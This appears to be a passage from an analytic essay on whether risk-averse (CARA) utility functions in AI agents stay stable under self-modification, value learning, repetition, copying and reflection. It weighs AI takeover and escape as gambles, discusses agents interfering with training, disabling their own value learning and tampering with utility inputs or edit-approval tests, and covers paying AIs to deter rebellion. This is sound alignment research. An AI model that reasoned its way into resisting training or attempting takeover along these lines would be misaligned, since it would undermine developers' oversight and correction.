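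The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to take the $40 either way. Theorem 15 generalises this result to any two policies that differ only in one edit, which the ignorant agent values equally. It predicts the future as though its present policy will continue, and neither its predictions nor its utilities depend on which edits it has made, so the edit doesn't affect the value it calculates. Such an agent could become linear by accident, and would then flip the coin. Someone might build such an agent by assuming that an agent's actions affect only the world outside it.

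The realistic agent refuses, as the informal argument for goal preservation predicts. By Theorem 16, if such an agent starts with the best policy by its initial utility function u_1, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by u_1. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a successor that would choose badly after some observation. In this model, the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting that successor would have a strictly lower expected value by u_1 than keeping the original policy, and the agent won't adopt it. The successor it does adopt will therefore also choose well by u_1, and the same argument applies at the next step.

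Hibbard had shown that an agent can be optimal without modifying itself, which is true even of an ignorant agent. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal realistic agent, including those that break ties at random. These agents may still modify themselves, but only in ways that do no harm as measured by u_1, their initial utility function.

An edit could in principle remove the agent's diminishing returns without harm. If the agent were certain that its only remaining choice was between $40 and a half chance of $60, it could safely switch to valuing money linearly, because a linear agent also takes the $40. But the agent never completely rules out an observation, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting the $100 coin flip is enough to make it refuse the edit.

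Everitt and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the inputs to its utility function. If an agent's utility depends on the bank balance it observes, it may keep its CARA formula but hack the bank's display to show a larger number.

### Whether trained systems fit the assumptions

Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that has an explicit utility function, can foresee the effects of its edits, and judges those effects by its current utility function. The agent's observations also can't depend on its edits, which excludes bargaining, as Hibbard's assumption does.

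The explicit utility function is the most doubtful of these for a system like a language model. A model trained to choose cautiously between gambles has no line of code that sets α = 0.01. It may behave as if α were 0.01 when the prizes are in dollars and 0.1 when they are in computing time, or change its answer when someone rewords the question.

Any behavior maximises some utility function. Everitt and colleagues construct one by giving each action a utility of 1 if the policy would have chosen it and 0 otherwise. But fitting a utility function to an AI's choices between gambles doesn't give the AI the realistic agent's way of evaluating edits, so an AI that takes the safer option merely out of habit might still agree to become linear in resources.

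The paper's assumption that the agent knows what its edits will do is also doubtful, and the paper recommends relaxing it in future work. A neural network that retrains itself or trains a successor can't simply read the new system's attitude to risk from the changes in its weights. A careful network can test the new version on a large set of gambles before handing over control, but it might still miss a change that appears only when the stakes are much higher than in the tests, where curvature matters most.

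Whether a system judges edits by its present utility function depends on how people build it. Some self-improving systems already edit their own code without doing this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, doesn't require proofs, despite its name. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes this kind of system as repeatedly editing its code and tools and relying on benchmark gains. The benchmark then replaces the theorems' utility function as the standard for judging edits. If the benchmark measured average profit over thousands of separate choices between $40 and a coin flip, a version that flipped the coin would average about $50 per choice and replace the cautious one, with no penalty for the loss of caution.

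The theorems support the claim that an agent will keep its diminishing returns to resources if it plans for outcomes, cares about them consistently and understands its own code, unless others respond to the self-modification itself. It is much less clear how closely a trained system must resemble such an agent for the conclusion to apply.

### Satisficers

A *satisficer* looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximizer. His argument might seem to apply to agents with diminishing returns, since they too seem content with modest amounts.

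Suppose an agent accepts any option with an expected value of at least $30. It would accept either the $40 or the coin flip, which has an expected value of $50. Someone then offers to turn it into an agent that maximises expected dollars. Its successor would choose the coin flip, so the edit also meets the $30 threshold. The agent may even have some reason to accept the edit, because a maximiser will be better at finding options that meet the threshold in the future. Theorem 16 doesn't apply, because the original agent never tried to pick the best option.

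The CARA agent maximises a function that happens to be concave. Unlike a satisficer, it doesn't regard 0.316 as good enough when it can have 0.330, so it has a reason to refuse the edit. It still has that reason when it is nearly satisfied. With $1,000, the agent is within 0.00005 of its ceiling, but a linear successor would stake the whole $1,000 on an even chance of $2,100 or nothing, which would cut the agent's expected utility roughly in half.

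An AI can have diminishing returns and also be a satisficer. Suppose it uses the CARA function but accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 0.3. It would accept the $40, the coin flip, and the edit that would make its utility function linear. This AI has the same utility function as the stable agent, but it has no reason to protect it. Developers who want an AI to stay cautious should therefore be wary of training it merely to accept reasonable offers, since that might produce a satisficer.

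### Agents that learn what to value

All the agents so far know what they value. A value learner is uncertain which utility function is the right one, and updates on evidence about it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a design of this type that Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has a pool U of possible utility functions, and a rule P(u | h) for how likely each one is to be correct after a history h. It then maximises the expected value of

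Σ P(u | h) u(h)

where the sum runs over all the functions in the pool. (They could differ in curvature, so evidence about values could also change how the agent gambles.)

As Hibbard observes, this sum is itself a utility function, because it assigns a number to each history by a rule that never changes. A Dewey agent is still maximising the same mixture when it moves its confidence from one function in the pool to another, even though we might say that its values have changed. It therefore has no reason to resist the evidence that shifts its confidence.

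An agent whose utility function simply changes as it learns is different. Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on trees and ponds, which cost a dollar each. It thinks there is a 60% chance that only trees have value and a 40% chance that only ponds do. A gardener who knows which is true offers to tell the agent.

A Dewey agent would pay up to $40 to learn which option is valuable. Without the gardener's help, it plants 100 trees, for an expected value of 60, whereas with help it buys 100 of whichever is valuable, for a value of 100.

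Suppose instead that the agent's present function assigns 0.6 to each tree and 0.4 to each pond, and that hearing the answer would replace this function with one that counts only trees or only ponds. If the agent avoids the gardener, it plants 100 trees, which it values at 60. If it listens, there is a 60% chance that it will plant 100 trees and a 40% chance that it will dig 100 ponds, which its present function values at only 40, so the expected value of listening is 52. The agent would therefore rather not listen, and it would pay up to $13 to remove its ability to learn. The two agents would spend the $100 in the same way if they never met the gardener.

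*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) makes this argument informally, using the example of a system that has mistakenly learned to value cheap robots that imitate happy people. More training data would correct the mistake, and the system would then make fewer of the robots. That is a loss by its present values, so it might remove its value-learning code if it can. Everitt and colleagues argue more firmly that this is a problem for realistic agents in general, because an agent will want to become one that doesn't learn if learning changes its initial utility function.

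This could matter for training an AI to be risk-averse. Suppose an AI's utility is linear early in training, and the AI understands that further training will make its utility concave. If the AI evaluates the future realistically, it has a reason to interfere with the training. A value learner that regarded the training as evidence about which utility function was right would have a reason to cooperate, but developers would have to build it to see the training that way.

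Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when an agent's present values will distort its learning of new ones, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. One way to make an agent indifferent is to compensate it for whatever it expects to lose from an update. In the example of the trees and ponds, the agent expects 52 points if it listens to the gardener and 60 if it doesn't, so it would get 8 extra points for listening. It would then no longer give up anything to avoid the lesson, nor would it give up anything to receive it.

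*Updating Utility Functions* proposes an agent that has a sequence of utility functions U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on, and tries to maximise the limit they approach. The agent would want to learn more about that limit, and would resist any edit that stopped it from maximising it. It would therefore protect its learning process, but not its current view of how fast returns to resources diminish.

Exact value learning is far beyond any real computer. According to *value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong discussion of Dewey's design, the agent looks through every possible future history to choose an action. A real system would have to take shortcuts. An obvious one is to score all futures with today's probabilities instead of working out what the agent would believe in each, but this would turn a Dewey agent into the one that pays to avoid the gardener.

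### Edits that damage an agent's ability to learn

An agent can also lose the ability to learn without having that as a goal. Wang and colleagues studied agents that can edit five parts of themselves: their learning algorithm, the set of hypotheses they can represent, their architecture, the computer they run on, and the procedure that approves edits. These parts don't include their utility function. An agent makes an edit only when it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility.

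In one of the paper's examples, an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can always fit the existing data at least as well, so the agent may keep raising the degree. But an agent with enough flexibility can fit any data perfectly and still predict new cases badly. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that the available hypotheses can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1.

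Wang and colleagues' main theorem states that some fixed amount of data is enough for reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all hypotheses the agent could reach through its own edits has finite VC dimension. They also prove that some agents will modify themselves in ways that lose this guarantee, but for this they assume that the agent's utility includes a bonus for flexibility itself.

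The agents in the paper are also shortsighted, whereas a Gödel machine counts all the later effects of an edit. If it could foresee that an edit would ruin its learning, and learning was useful to it, it wouldn't make the edit. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees for independent samples from a fixed source. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, and the paper acknowledges that modern neural networks often do much better than such guarantees suggest.

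As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests. The edit must reduce errors on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new hypotheses must stay within a limit on flexibility that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If an agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best possible rate is 10%, and τ is 2%, it can accept at most ten edits. But an agent that can edit the tests may have a reason to weaken them. Protecting the tests requires a further safeguard, which itself needs protection, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

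This bears more on derived utility than on the utility function itself, and it doesn't show that an agent would change the shape of that function. An agent could preserve its final goal but damage its ability to learn, then wrongly conclude that resources never run out, which would make it bolder. It could also end up too cautious. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may remove a built-in habit of exploring, because exploration typically lowers expected utility. An agent that wants trees and stops experimenting might never discover a cheap way to plant them, and so would stay cautious with money.

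*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this work to correction by humans. Developers' feedback is also data that an AI has to learn from, so edits that improve its performance could leave it unable to generalise from that feedback. If developers then found that training had produced the wrong value of α, they might be unable to correct it, even if the AI did not object.

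## Repeated choices, many copies and a large universe

A cautious agent can start accepting gambles without changing its utility function. According to several arguments, it will do so once it considers that it will face many more choices, that copies of it face the same choice, or that the universe is so large that its own share hardly matters. If one of these arguments works, we still need to know whether the agent would want a different utility function or whether its existing one already favors the gamble.

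### Playing the same gamble many times

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) describes offering his lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

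The economist Samuelson thought this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach along the way. Then he would do better to refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 turned out, so a hundred bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to taking no bets at all.

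A CARA agent that refuses the bet once always meets Samuelson's condition, because its wealth doesn't affect its choices. The proof takes two lines. Write X for the gain from one bet and E for the probability-weighted average. The agent refuses one bet if

E[e^(−αX)] > 1

and for n independent bets

E[e^(−α(X_1 + … + X_n))] = (E[e^(−αX)])^n > 1

so it refuses those too. With α = 0.01, the average for Samuelson's bet is ½e^(−2) + ½e, or 1.427. The agent dislikes one bet as much as losing $35.54, and a hundred bets as much as losing $3,554. If α were below about 0.0048, it would accept one bet and also any number of them.

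Other concave agents can change their minds. Suppose an agent with no money faces the choice between $40 and the coin flip for $100 several times. It could take the sure sum every time or flip every time:

| Number of choices | √w: always $40 | √w: always flip | CARA: always $40 | CARA: always flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 8.94 | 8.54 | 0.551 | 0.532 |
| 3 | 10.95 | 11.22 | 0.699 | 0.680 |
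| 10 | 20.00 | 22.04 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

With three choices, the square-root agent prefers flipping every time to never flipping. It can do better by basing each choice on earlier results. With two choices, its best plan is to flip first, then flip again if it wins or take the $40 if it loses. This plan has an expected utility of 9.20, which is higher than that of always flipping or never flipping.

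So looking ahead makes this agent more willing to gamble, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to become linear, because the agent can already use its original function to decide when to gamble and when to stop. A linear successor would flip both times, which the square-root agent values at only 8.54.

Philosophers have used calculations like these to argue that risk aversion makes little difference in practice. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2023), examined such arguments, including versions by Johanna Thoma, Orri Stefánsson and Michael Zhao. In one example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. A donor with square-root utility needs more than 2,540 repetitions before the gamble becomes the better policy. If utility is ln(v + 1), where v is the number of people cured, it takes at least 5,060. A CARA donor who prefers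 the certain cure in a single choice still prefers it over any number of repetitions.

Wilkinson also offers a general theorem about *absolute risk aversion*, the rate at which the slope of the utility function falls, as a proportion of the slope itself. For a CARA agent this is always α. According to the theorem, if absolute risk aversion steadily rises or steadily falls with wealth, then with enough repetitions the agent will choose the option with the higher expected value. This is too broad. For example, the function −e^(−0.01w) − e^(−0.02w) has absolute risk aversion that steadily falls as wealth rises. But taking Samuelson's bet lowers the expected value of both terms, however many times the bet is repeated, so an agent with this utility function never accepts.

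Economists have found exceptions among more ordinary functions too. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considered people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, and ruled out bets that could leave them with nothing. Someone with the utility function −1/w accepts one of Samuelson's bets with $401 or more but needs $1,103 to accept eleven, so adding bets makes the offer less attractive to them. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. But as Whelan explains, Ross's conditions require a limit to how much utility a loss can take away and no limit to how much a gain can add, and −1/w meets neither requirement.

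The long-run argument also requires the later gambles to be large enough compared with the present one. If the square-root agent has only one choice left, it prefers the coin flip to the $40 once it has more than $22.50. With stakes a billion times larger, it needs more than $22.5 billion. Wilkinson makes a similar point about a political leader deciding whether to start a war. An AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover is also a rare choice with enormous stakes, so we can infer little about it from a habit of accepting small gambles.

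### Agents with a reason to bind themselves

Some agents are cautious because their decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even though their utility is linear in money. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed such a rule, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function r(p) of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², Samuelson's bet is worth

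−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

so the agent refuses it. But as Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates, this agent values a hundred such bets at $4,004.56. It has exactly the preferences of Samuelson's colleague.

Now suppose the agent is offered one bet a day for a hundred days. On the last day, it will see a single bet worth −$25 and refuse. Knowing this, it will treat the second-to-last bet as a single bet too and refuse it, and so on back to the first day, so it gains nothing. At the start, it would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind itself to accept every bet.

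Here a long run of choices does give the agent a motive to modify itself. If it could edit its program, it could install a rule that accepts all hundred bets, which would be a large improvement by its present attitudes. It would only need to stop reconsidering each bet separately, and could keep its utility function, which is already linear. An agent that sticks to the best plan it can make at the outset, a policy called *resolute choice*, gets the same benefit without editing its program.

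Thoma argues that a resolute agent of this type should consider all the risky choices of its life together, and would then behave approximately like an expected utility maximiser. Even an agent that reconsiders every day may accept the bets if it never knows which will be the last, because it has no known final day to reason back from.

An expected utility maximiser has no such motive to bind itself, because the plan that looks best at the start still looks best when it is time to act. Caution from a concave utility function is therefore more stable than caution from Buchak's rule.

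### Copies that make the same choice

An AI may run as thousands of copies, and each may know that the others will probably choose as it does. This matters most under *evidential decision theory*, which judges an option by what choosing it would be evidence for. Under this theory, if my taking a gamble is strong evidence that a million others like me will take theirs, I should evaluate a million gambles rather than one. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory therefore implies risk neutrality, at least for moral decisions and on plausible assumptions about the world.

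If three copies of the square-root agent each have their own coin and care only about the total they receive, the figures are the same as for three repeated choices. The copies prefer three flips, worth 11.22, to three sure payments, worth 10.95. Three CARA copies still prefer the sure payments. Forethought cites this as one of CARA's advantages, since neither repeating a gamble nor having many copies gives a CARA agent a reason to take gambles it would otherwise refuse.

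The argument also depends on whether the copies care about one another's money. Forethought describes two kinds of AI. One values $5 equally whether it or another copy receives it. The other places no value on another copy's $5, so it has no reason to take the other coins into account. Since developers may not know which kind they have, Forethought recommends paying every copy.

It also matters whether the copies' gambles succeed or fail separately. Suppose a single coin decides the result for k copies. Together they can have $40k for sure or a half chance of $100k, and

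√(40k) > ½√(100k)

for every k. The square-root copies now take the sure payments however many of them there are. CARA copies become more cautious than a single CARA agent would be. With ten copies and one coin, α = 0.01 gives the sure payments a value of 0.982 and the gamble only 0.500.

A coordinated takeover attempt is probably more like one gamble than many independent ones, because the copies have the same abilities and blind spots, and if developers caught one copy they would probably look hard at the rest. The copies can therefore have a reason to take risks on small, separate gambles without having much reason to risk rebellion.

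### A tiny part of a vast universe

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent should be linear in whatever it ultimately values because the universe is so large. His example is happy human lives. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so the total number of happy lives across all branches is enormous, and almost none of them depend on what we do here. Hubinger argues that even if the value of happy lives rises along a curve that flattens, we only move along a tiny part of it. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so each extra life adds practically the same amount of value.

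To see how this works, let N be the number of happy lives elsewhere and n the number the agent adds, and let its utility be log(N + n). It can add 40 lives for sure, or flip a coin to add 100 or none. At N = 10, the sure option is worth log 50, or 3.91, and the gamble is worth ½ log 10 + ½ log 110, or 3.50, so the agent takes the 40. At N = 1,000,000, it takes the gamble. The table gives the number of certain lives that the agent would value as much as the coin flip:

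| Lives elsewhere | Value of the flip with log(N + n) | Value of the flip with CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 lives | 38.0 lives |
| 80 | 40.0 lives | 38.0 lives |
| 1,000 | 48.8 lives | 38.0 lives |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0 lives | 38.0 lives |

The logarithmic agent changes its choice when N passes 80, but its utility function is the same in every row. If it learns that the universe is much larger than it thought, it acts on a new belief. It would be unwise to also switch to a linear utility function, because if it later discovered that there are only ten lives elsewhere, it would want to go back to the sure 40, and a linear successor wouldn't.

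The CARA agent takes the sure 40 in every row, even though its utility function is also smooth. A stretch of the curve is nearly straight only if the slope hardly changes along it. With log(N + n), the slope is 1/(N + n), so when N is a million, adding 100 lives lowers the slope by about 0.01%. With CARA, adding 100 lives lowers the slope by 63% wherever the agent starts, because e^(−0.01 × 100) is 0.37. For the CARA curve to be nearly straight, the stakes have to be small compared with 1/α, which is 100 lives here, however large the total is.

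Hubinger's argument thus works for utility functions whose absolute risk aversion shrinks towards zero as the total grows, such as logarithms and square roots. The argument is about final goals. Hubinger says it doesn't show that anyone should have linear returns to money, since those returns also depend on what money can buy.

Wei Dai questioned whether we can add up lives in this way, since a life very like one that already exists might add less value. Hubinger replied that a concern for variety would, if anything, push towards increasing returns, because it is easier to make lives different from each other when they are concentrated in one place. This reply assumes that variety matters across all branches rather than within each one. Hubinger thinks it would be strange to care about variety within each branch, like caring about the number of happy people per acre.

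Another objection is that many similar agents across the universe may make the same choice, in which case the stakes grow along with N. If k such agents choose alike and all win or lose together, the logarithmic agent prefers the sure option whenever N is less than 80 times k. Hubinger regards correlated choices as the main way his argument could fail, but he thinks agents in very different versions of Earth aren't correlated closely enough to change the conclusion.

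The requirement that they win or lose together matters, and another critic of the argument raised it in a different form. A quantum coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others, so the gains and losses average out across them, but a bet on an unknown digit of π has the same result in every branch. So even if the multiverse argument makes an agent linear when it bets on quantum coins, the agent might stay cautious when it bets on the digit.

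The agent may also be uncertain about the size of the universe. Suppose it gives equal odds to N = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000. One extra life adds about a thousand times as much to log(N + n) in the smaller universe as in the larger one. The agent would therefore give up hundreds of lives in the larger universe to add one in the smaller, whereas a linear agent would trade them one for one.

It is also odd for an agent's choice between 40 lives and a coin flip to depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, lists this sort of dependence on remote, unaffected events among the drawbacks of refusing to prefer tiny chances of enormous value. Linear and CARA agents seem to avoid this dependence. Forethought notes that only these two kinds of expected-utility preference stay the same when we add an independent random amount to every option.

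### Testing the case for CARA

Forethought's case that CARA preferences are reflectively stable draws on these results. CARA agents have no circular preferences for anyone to exploit, and if their probabilities are coherent, nobody can sell them a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Repetition and copying don't alter their choices. Real AIs can only approximate CARA, which may leave them open to some exploitation. But this is due to limited computing power, and Forethought argues that changing their preferences wouldn't fix it.

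The point about exploitation removes one possible reason to abandon CARA, but it doesn't show that an agent would endorse its CARA preferences if it examined them. A linear agent is just as hard to exploit, and so is an agent that gives no value to any dollar after the 394th. An agent can have consistent preferences and still come to think them silly. Whether it would do so depends on how it reflects on its values, including whether it is uncertain about them.

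The immunity to repetition is real, but it requires the utility function to keep its exact shape at all levels of wealth. Suppose training produces an AI with the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + 0.000000001w

At first, this AI behaves almost exactly like our CARA agent and takes the $40, because the linear term is too small to matter. But the CARA term flattens so quickly that the linear term eventually determines the AI's choices. Once the AI has more than about $1,412, it prefers the coin flip. If it starts with nothing and has to choose a single policy for 38 choices, it prefers to flip every time. Because the linear term has no upper limit, a large enough prize would tempt the AI to rebel from the start.

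The AI in this example never revises its preferences, so an argument that it would have no reason to revise them doesn't help. Forethought hopes that loose approximations to CARA will be good enough, and says that an AI only needs to prefer the payments developers actually offer over the takeover opportunities that arise. That may well be true, but then we can't infer its behavior at high stakes from the theorem about exact CARA agents.

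Losses create a different difficulty. The CARA function is bounded above but not below, and it falls exponentially below zero. This is why the CARA agent so dislikes a hundred of Samuelson's bets. Almost all of its expected disutility comes from sequences with around 95 losing tosses. The probability of exactly 95 losses is about 6 × 10^(−23), but the net loss would be $8,500, which has a disutility of about e^85. Forethought gives a similar example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

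The claim that background uncertainty makes no difference can fail if large losses are too likely. Suppose the agent's other affairs will add or subtract an unknown amount Y, with gains and losses equally likely, and the probability falls by a factor of e for every $200 further from zero. The disutility of a loss grows by a factor of e for every $100, so larger losses contribute more to the average, and E[e^(−0.01Y)] is infinite. Both the $40 and the coin flip then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent's formula no longer ranks them.

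There is another way to compare the options. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with more than that, and for some amounts a better one. It's hard to see why anyone who wants more money would choose the dominated option. With this background, the coin flip dominates the sure $40:

| Chance of ending with more than... | With the $40 | With the coin flip |
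|---|---|---|
| −$1,000 | 99.724% | 99.729% |
| $0 | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.41% | 0.45% |

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops stochastic dominance into a general theory of choice. According to Wilkinson's summary of a result of this kind, the option with the higher expected value can come to dominate the other when background uncertainty is large enough. The shape of the uncertainty also matters. If Y follows a bell curve, however wide, E[e^(−0.01Y)] is finite and the CARA agent still takes the $40. If the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than any exponential curve, E[e^(−αY)] is infinite for every positive α, so making the agent less cautious wouldn't solve the problem.

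Forethought gives an example in which a successful rebellion yields 1,000 extra paperclips and removes background uncertainty. It finds that however variable the other outcomes are, the necessary payment rises only from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18. This result holds however large E[e^(−αY)] is, as long as it is finite. If it is infinite, cooperating has an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does rebelling, because rebellion might fail. The formula then ranks neither option above the other, whatever the payment.

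How much this matters depends on what the agent cares about. If its utility depends only on the money it holds, and it can't hold less than nothing, then its utility is always between 0 and 1 and the averages are finite. If its final goal can go arbitrarily badly, the averages may not be finite, and it would need a further rule for comparing options. If it adopted stochastic dominance, its uncertainty about distant events, such as those in ancient Egypt, might lead it to flip the coin. But this doesn't give it a reason to switch to linear utility when its background uncertainty is modest and the averages are still finite.

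Critics of Forethought's report have also objected that the AI's utility has no lower bound. Wei Dai suggested that an outsider could threaten to make a vast number of red paperclips unless the AI helped it seize power. Slightly reducing the chance of that outcome could be worth more to the AI than all its wages. Thornley replied that developers can watch the AI far more closely than an outsider can, and can reward it for reporting threats, so reporting would probably reduce the risk more than giving in.

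If that reply fails, the AI has a reason to set a lower bound on its utility that others can see, much as a victim of Pascal's mugging has a reason to bound its utility. This edit would not change the AI's attitude to gains, so the AI would still prefer the $40 to the coin flip.

Wei Dai's other objection is that the AI might do better to escape now because of the long-run risk of staying. Each day there is some chance that the developers will fail, or decide to take away the AI's wealth. At one chance in 10,000 a day, the risk over ten years is about 31%, which is more than the 20% risk of a failed escape in Salamon's toy problem. Thornley answered that a CARA AI mostly cares about getting roughly the next $400, whatever it already has. At $10 a day, that takes 40 days, over which the risk is only 0.4%. His answer seems right if the AI can spend its wages on lasting achievements as it goes.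 If it has to save them, and the developers could confiscate everything, the ten-year risk still matters.

He also questioned whether any final goal would really produce CARA preferences over resources. Suppose an AI expects an all-out war in which the winner decides whether the universe fills with red paperclips. Resources would be nearly worthless to it until it had almost enough to win, and then extremely valuable, so it might gamble to reach that point even though its final goal was concave. Thornley agreed that an AI with these beliefs would behave this way, but thought the beliefs unlikely. He argued that the AI would be cautious again if it thought there was even a fairly small chance that modest resources would limit the damage.

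## How reflection might revise an agent's values

A CARA agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still wonder whether they are the right ones. What it does next depends on what kind of thing its values are. They may be a fixed utility function, in which case reflection can correct only the agent's beliefs and its choice of means. They may be estimates of something the agent wants to get right. Or they may be whatever results when the agent reconciles its general principles with its judgments about particular cases.

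Suppose the agent learns that a year of reading philosophy would leave it with utility linear in resources. If its values are a fixed function, it should avoid the reading, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. If its values are estimates, and it trusts the reading to improve them, it can skip the year and become risk-neutral about resources now. If its values come from balancing principles and cases, the prediction is one more consideration, which could count for or against the change.

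### Values as a fixed function

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, adapts an argument from David Hume into a dilemma for any agent that changes a final goal. If the agent has a reason for the change, the old goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard was the agent's real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

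On this view, reflection doesn't change the CARA agent's α, as the theorems about realistic agents imply. But it can remove concavity that came from a belief, as in the tree-planter's case.

People don't obviously fit this account. Petersen observes that when Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to money, we think both that his fundamental values have changed and that he is better for it. One could reply that he always wanted happiness and has just found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of looks a lot like choosing a goal. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists the messiness of human motivation as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals, but finds none of them conclusive. An AI that learned its values from human writing and human feedback might be more like Scrooge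 than like an agent whose values are given by a formula.

### Values as estimates

If values are estimates, they must be estimates of something. One candidate is the advice of a better-informed self. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call views like this *ideal-advisor theories*.

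If we apply such a theory to the coin flip, the fully informed advisor knows how the coin will land, so it will recommend flipping if the coin will land heads and taking the $40 if it will land tails. We can't infer the shape of anyone's utility function from that advice. We have to ask instead what the advisor would recommend to an agent that can't know how the coin will land, and the advisor's extra information about coins and dollars doesn't determine the answer.

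The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that the advisor may be unable to compare lives as it is supposed to. If it experiences them one after another, the earlier ones will affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it's unclear how it could rank them at the end. Judging curvature requires this kind of comparison, because the advisor must decide whether going from $40 to $100 improves a life as much as going from nothing to $40. An advisor that experienced poverty last might answer differently from one that experienced it first. Sobel also worried that the advisor might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and not want us to go on living them.

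Connie Rosati made two further objections. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argued that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and an advisor transformed by unlimited information might care about quite different things. She also doubted that any single person could fully appreciate every possible life, because appreciating some lives may require traits that make it harder to appreciate others.

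Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses a similar idea to decide what a powerful AI should do. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. Suppose half of humanity turned out to be linear on reflection and the other half CARA. The AI would have no instruction for choosing between the $40 and the coin flip. It would still choose the $40 over a 10% chance of $100, because both halves prefer the $40.

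Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. If one such fact is that every extra happy life adds the same value, then an agent that wants to do what is best, and has concave utility in lives, has made a mistake about ethics. But learning the fact might not change what the agent does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that moral beliefs may or may not be motivating in themselves. If they are, people may prefer not to learn a truth that would move them to act against their interests. If they aren't, people could accept the truth and carry on as before. Similarly, a CARA agent with no wish to get its values right could avoid the subject, or agree that linear utility is correct and still take the $40.

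### Acting on uncertain values

An agent that treats its values as estimates usually has to act before it is sure of them. Let the agent give 0.9 credence to u = 1 − e^(−0.01w) and 0.1 to u = w/100, and let it maximise the average of the two, weighted by credence. The sure $40 is then worth

0.9 × 0.330 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.337

and the coin flip for $100 is worth 0.334, so the agent takes the $40. If the amounts are a hundred times larger, it prefers a half chance of $10,000, worth 5.45, to a sure $4,000, worth 4.90. It gambles despite being 90% confident that it shouldn't.

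But although w/100 and w/1,000,000 represent exactly the same preferences among gambles, they have very different effects on the average:

| Choice | With w/100 | With w/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40, or a half chance of $100 | 0.337 and 0.334: takes the $40 | 0.297 and 0.284: takes the $40 |
| $4,000, or a half chance of $10,000 | 4.90 and 5.45: gambles | 0.9004 and 0.4505: takes the $4,000 |
| $40 million, or a half chance of $100 million | 40,000.9 and 50,000.45: gambles | 4.90 and 5.45: gambles |

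How strongly uncertainty pulls the agent towards linear utility depends on how it compares the two scales. Rescaling raises the prize at which the agent starts to gamble from about $4,500 to about $45 million, but it doesn't remove the pull.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), found the same pattern in the question of how good it is for a given number of people to exist at a given level of well-being. On the Total View, value is the sum of everyone's well-being, so it is linear in the number of equally happy people. On the Average View, value is the average well-being. Suppose population A has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. B is better by 200 on the Total View and worse by 25 on the Average View, so someone who gives each view half their credence should apparently choose B. But if we multiply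 all the Average View's numbers by a million, which changes none of its rankings, that person should choose A.

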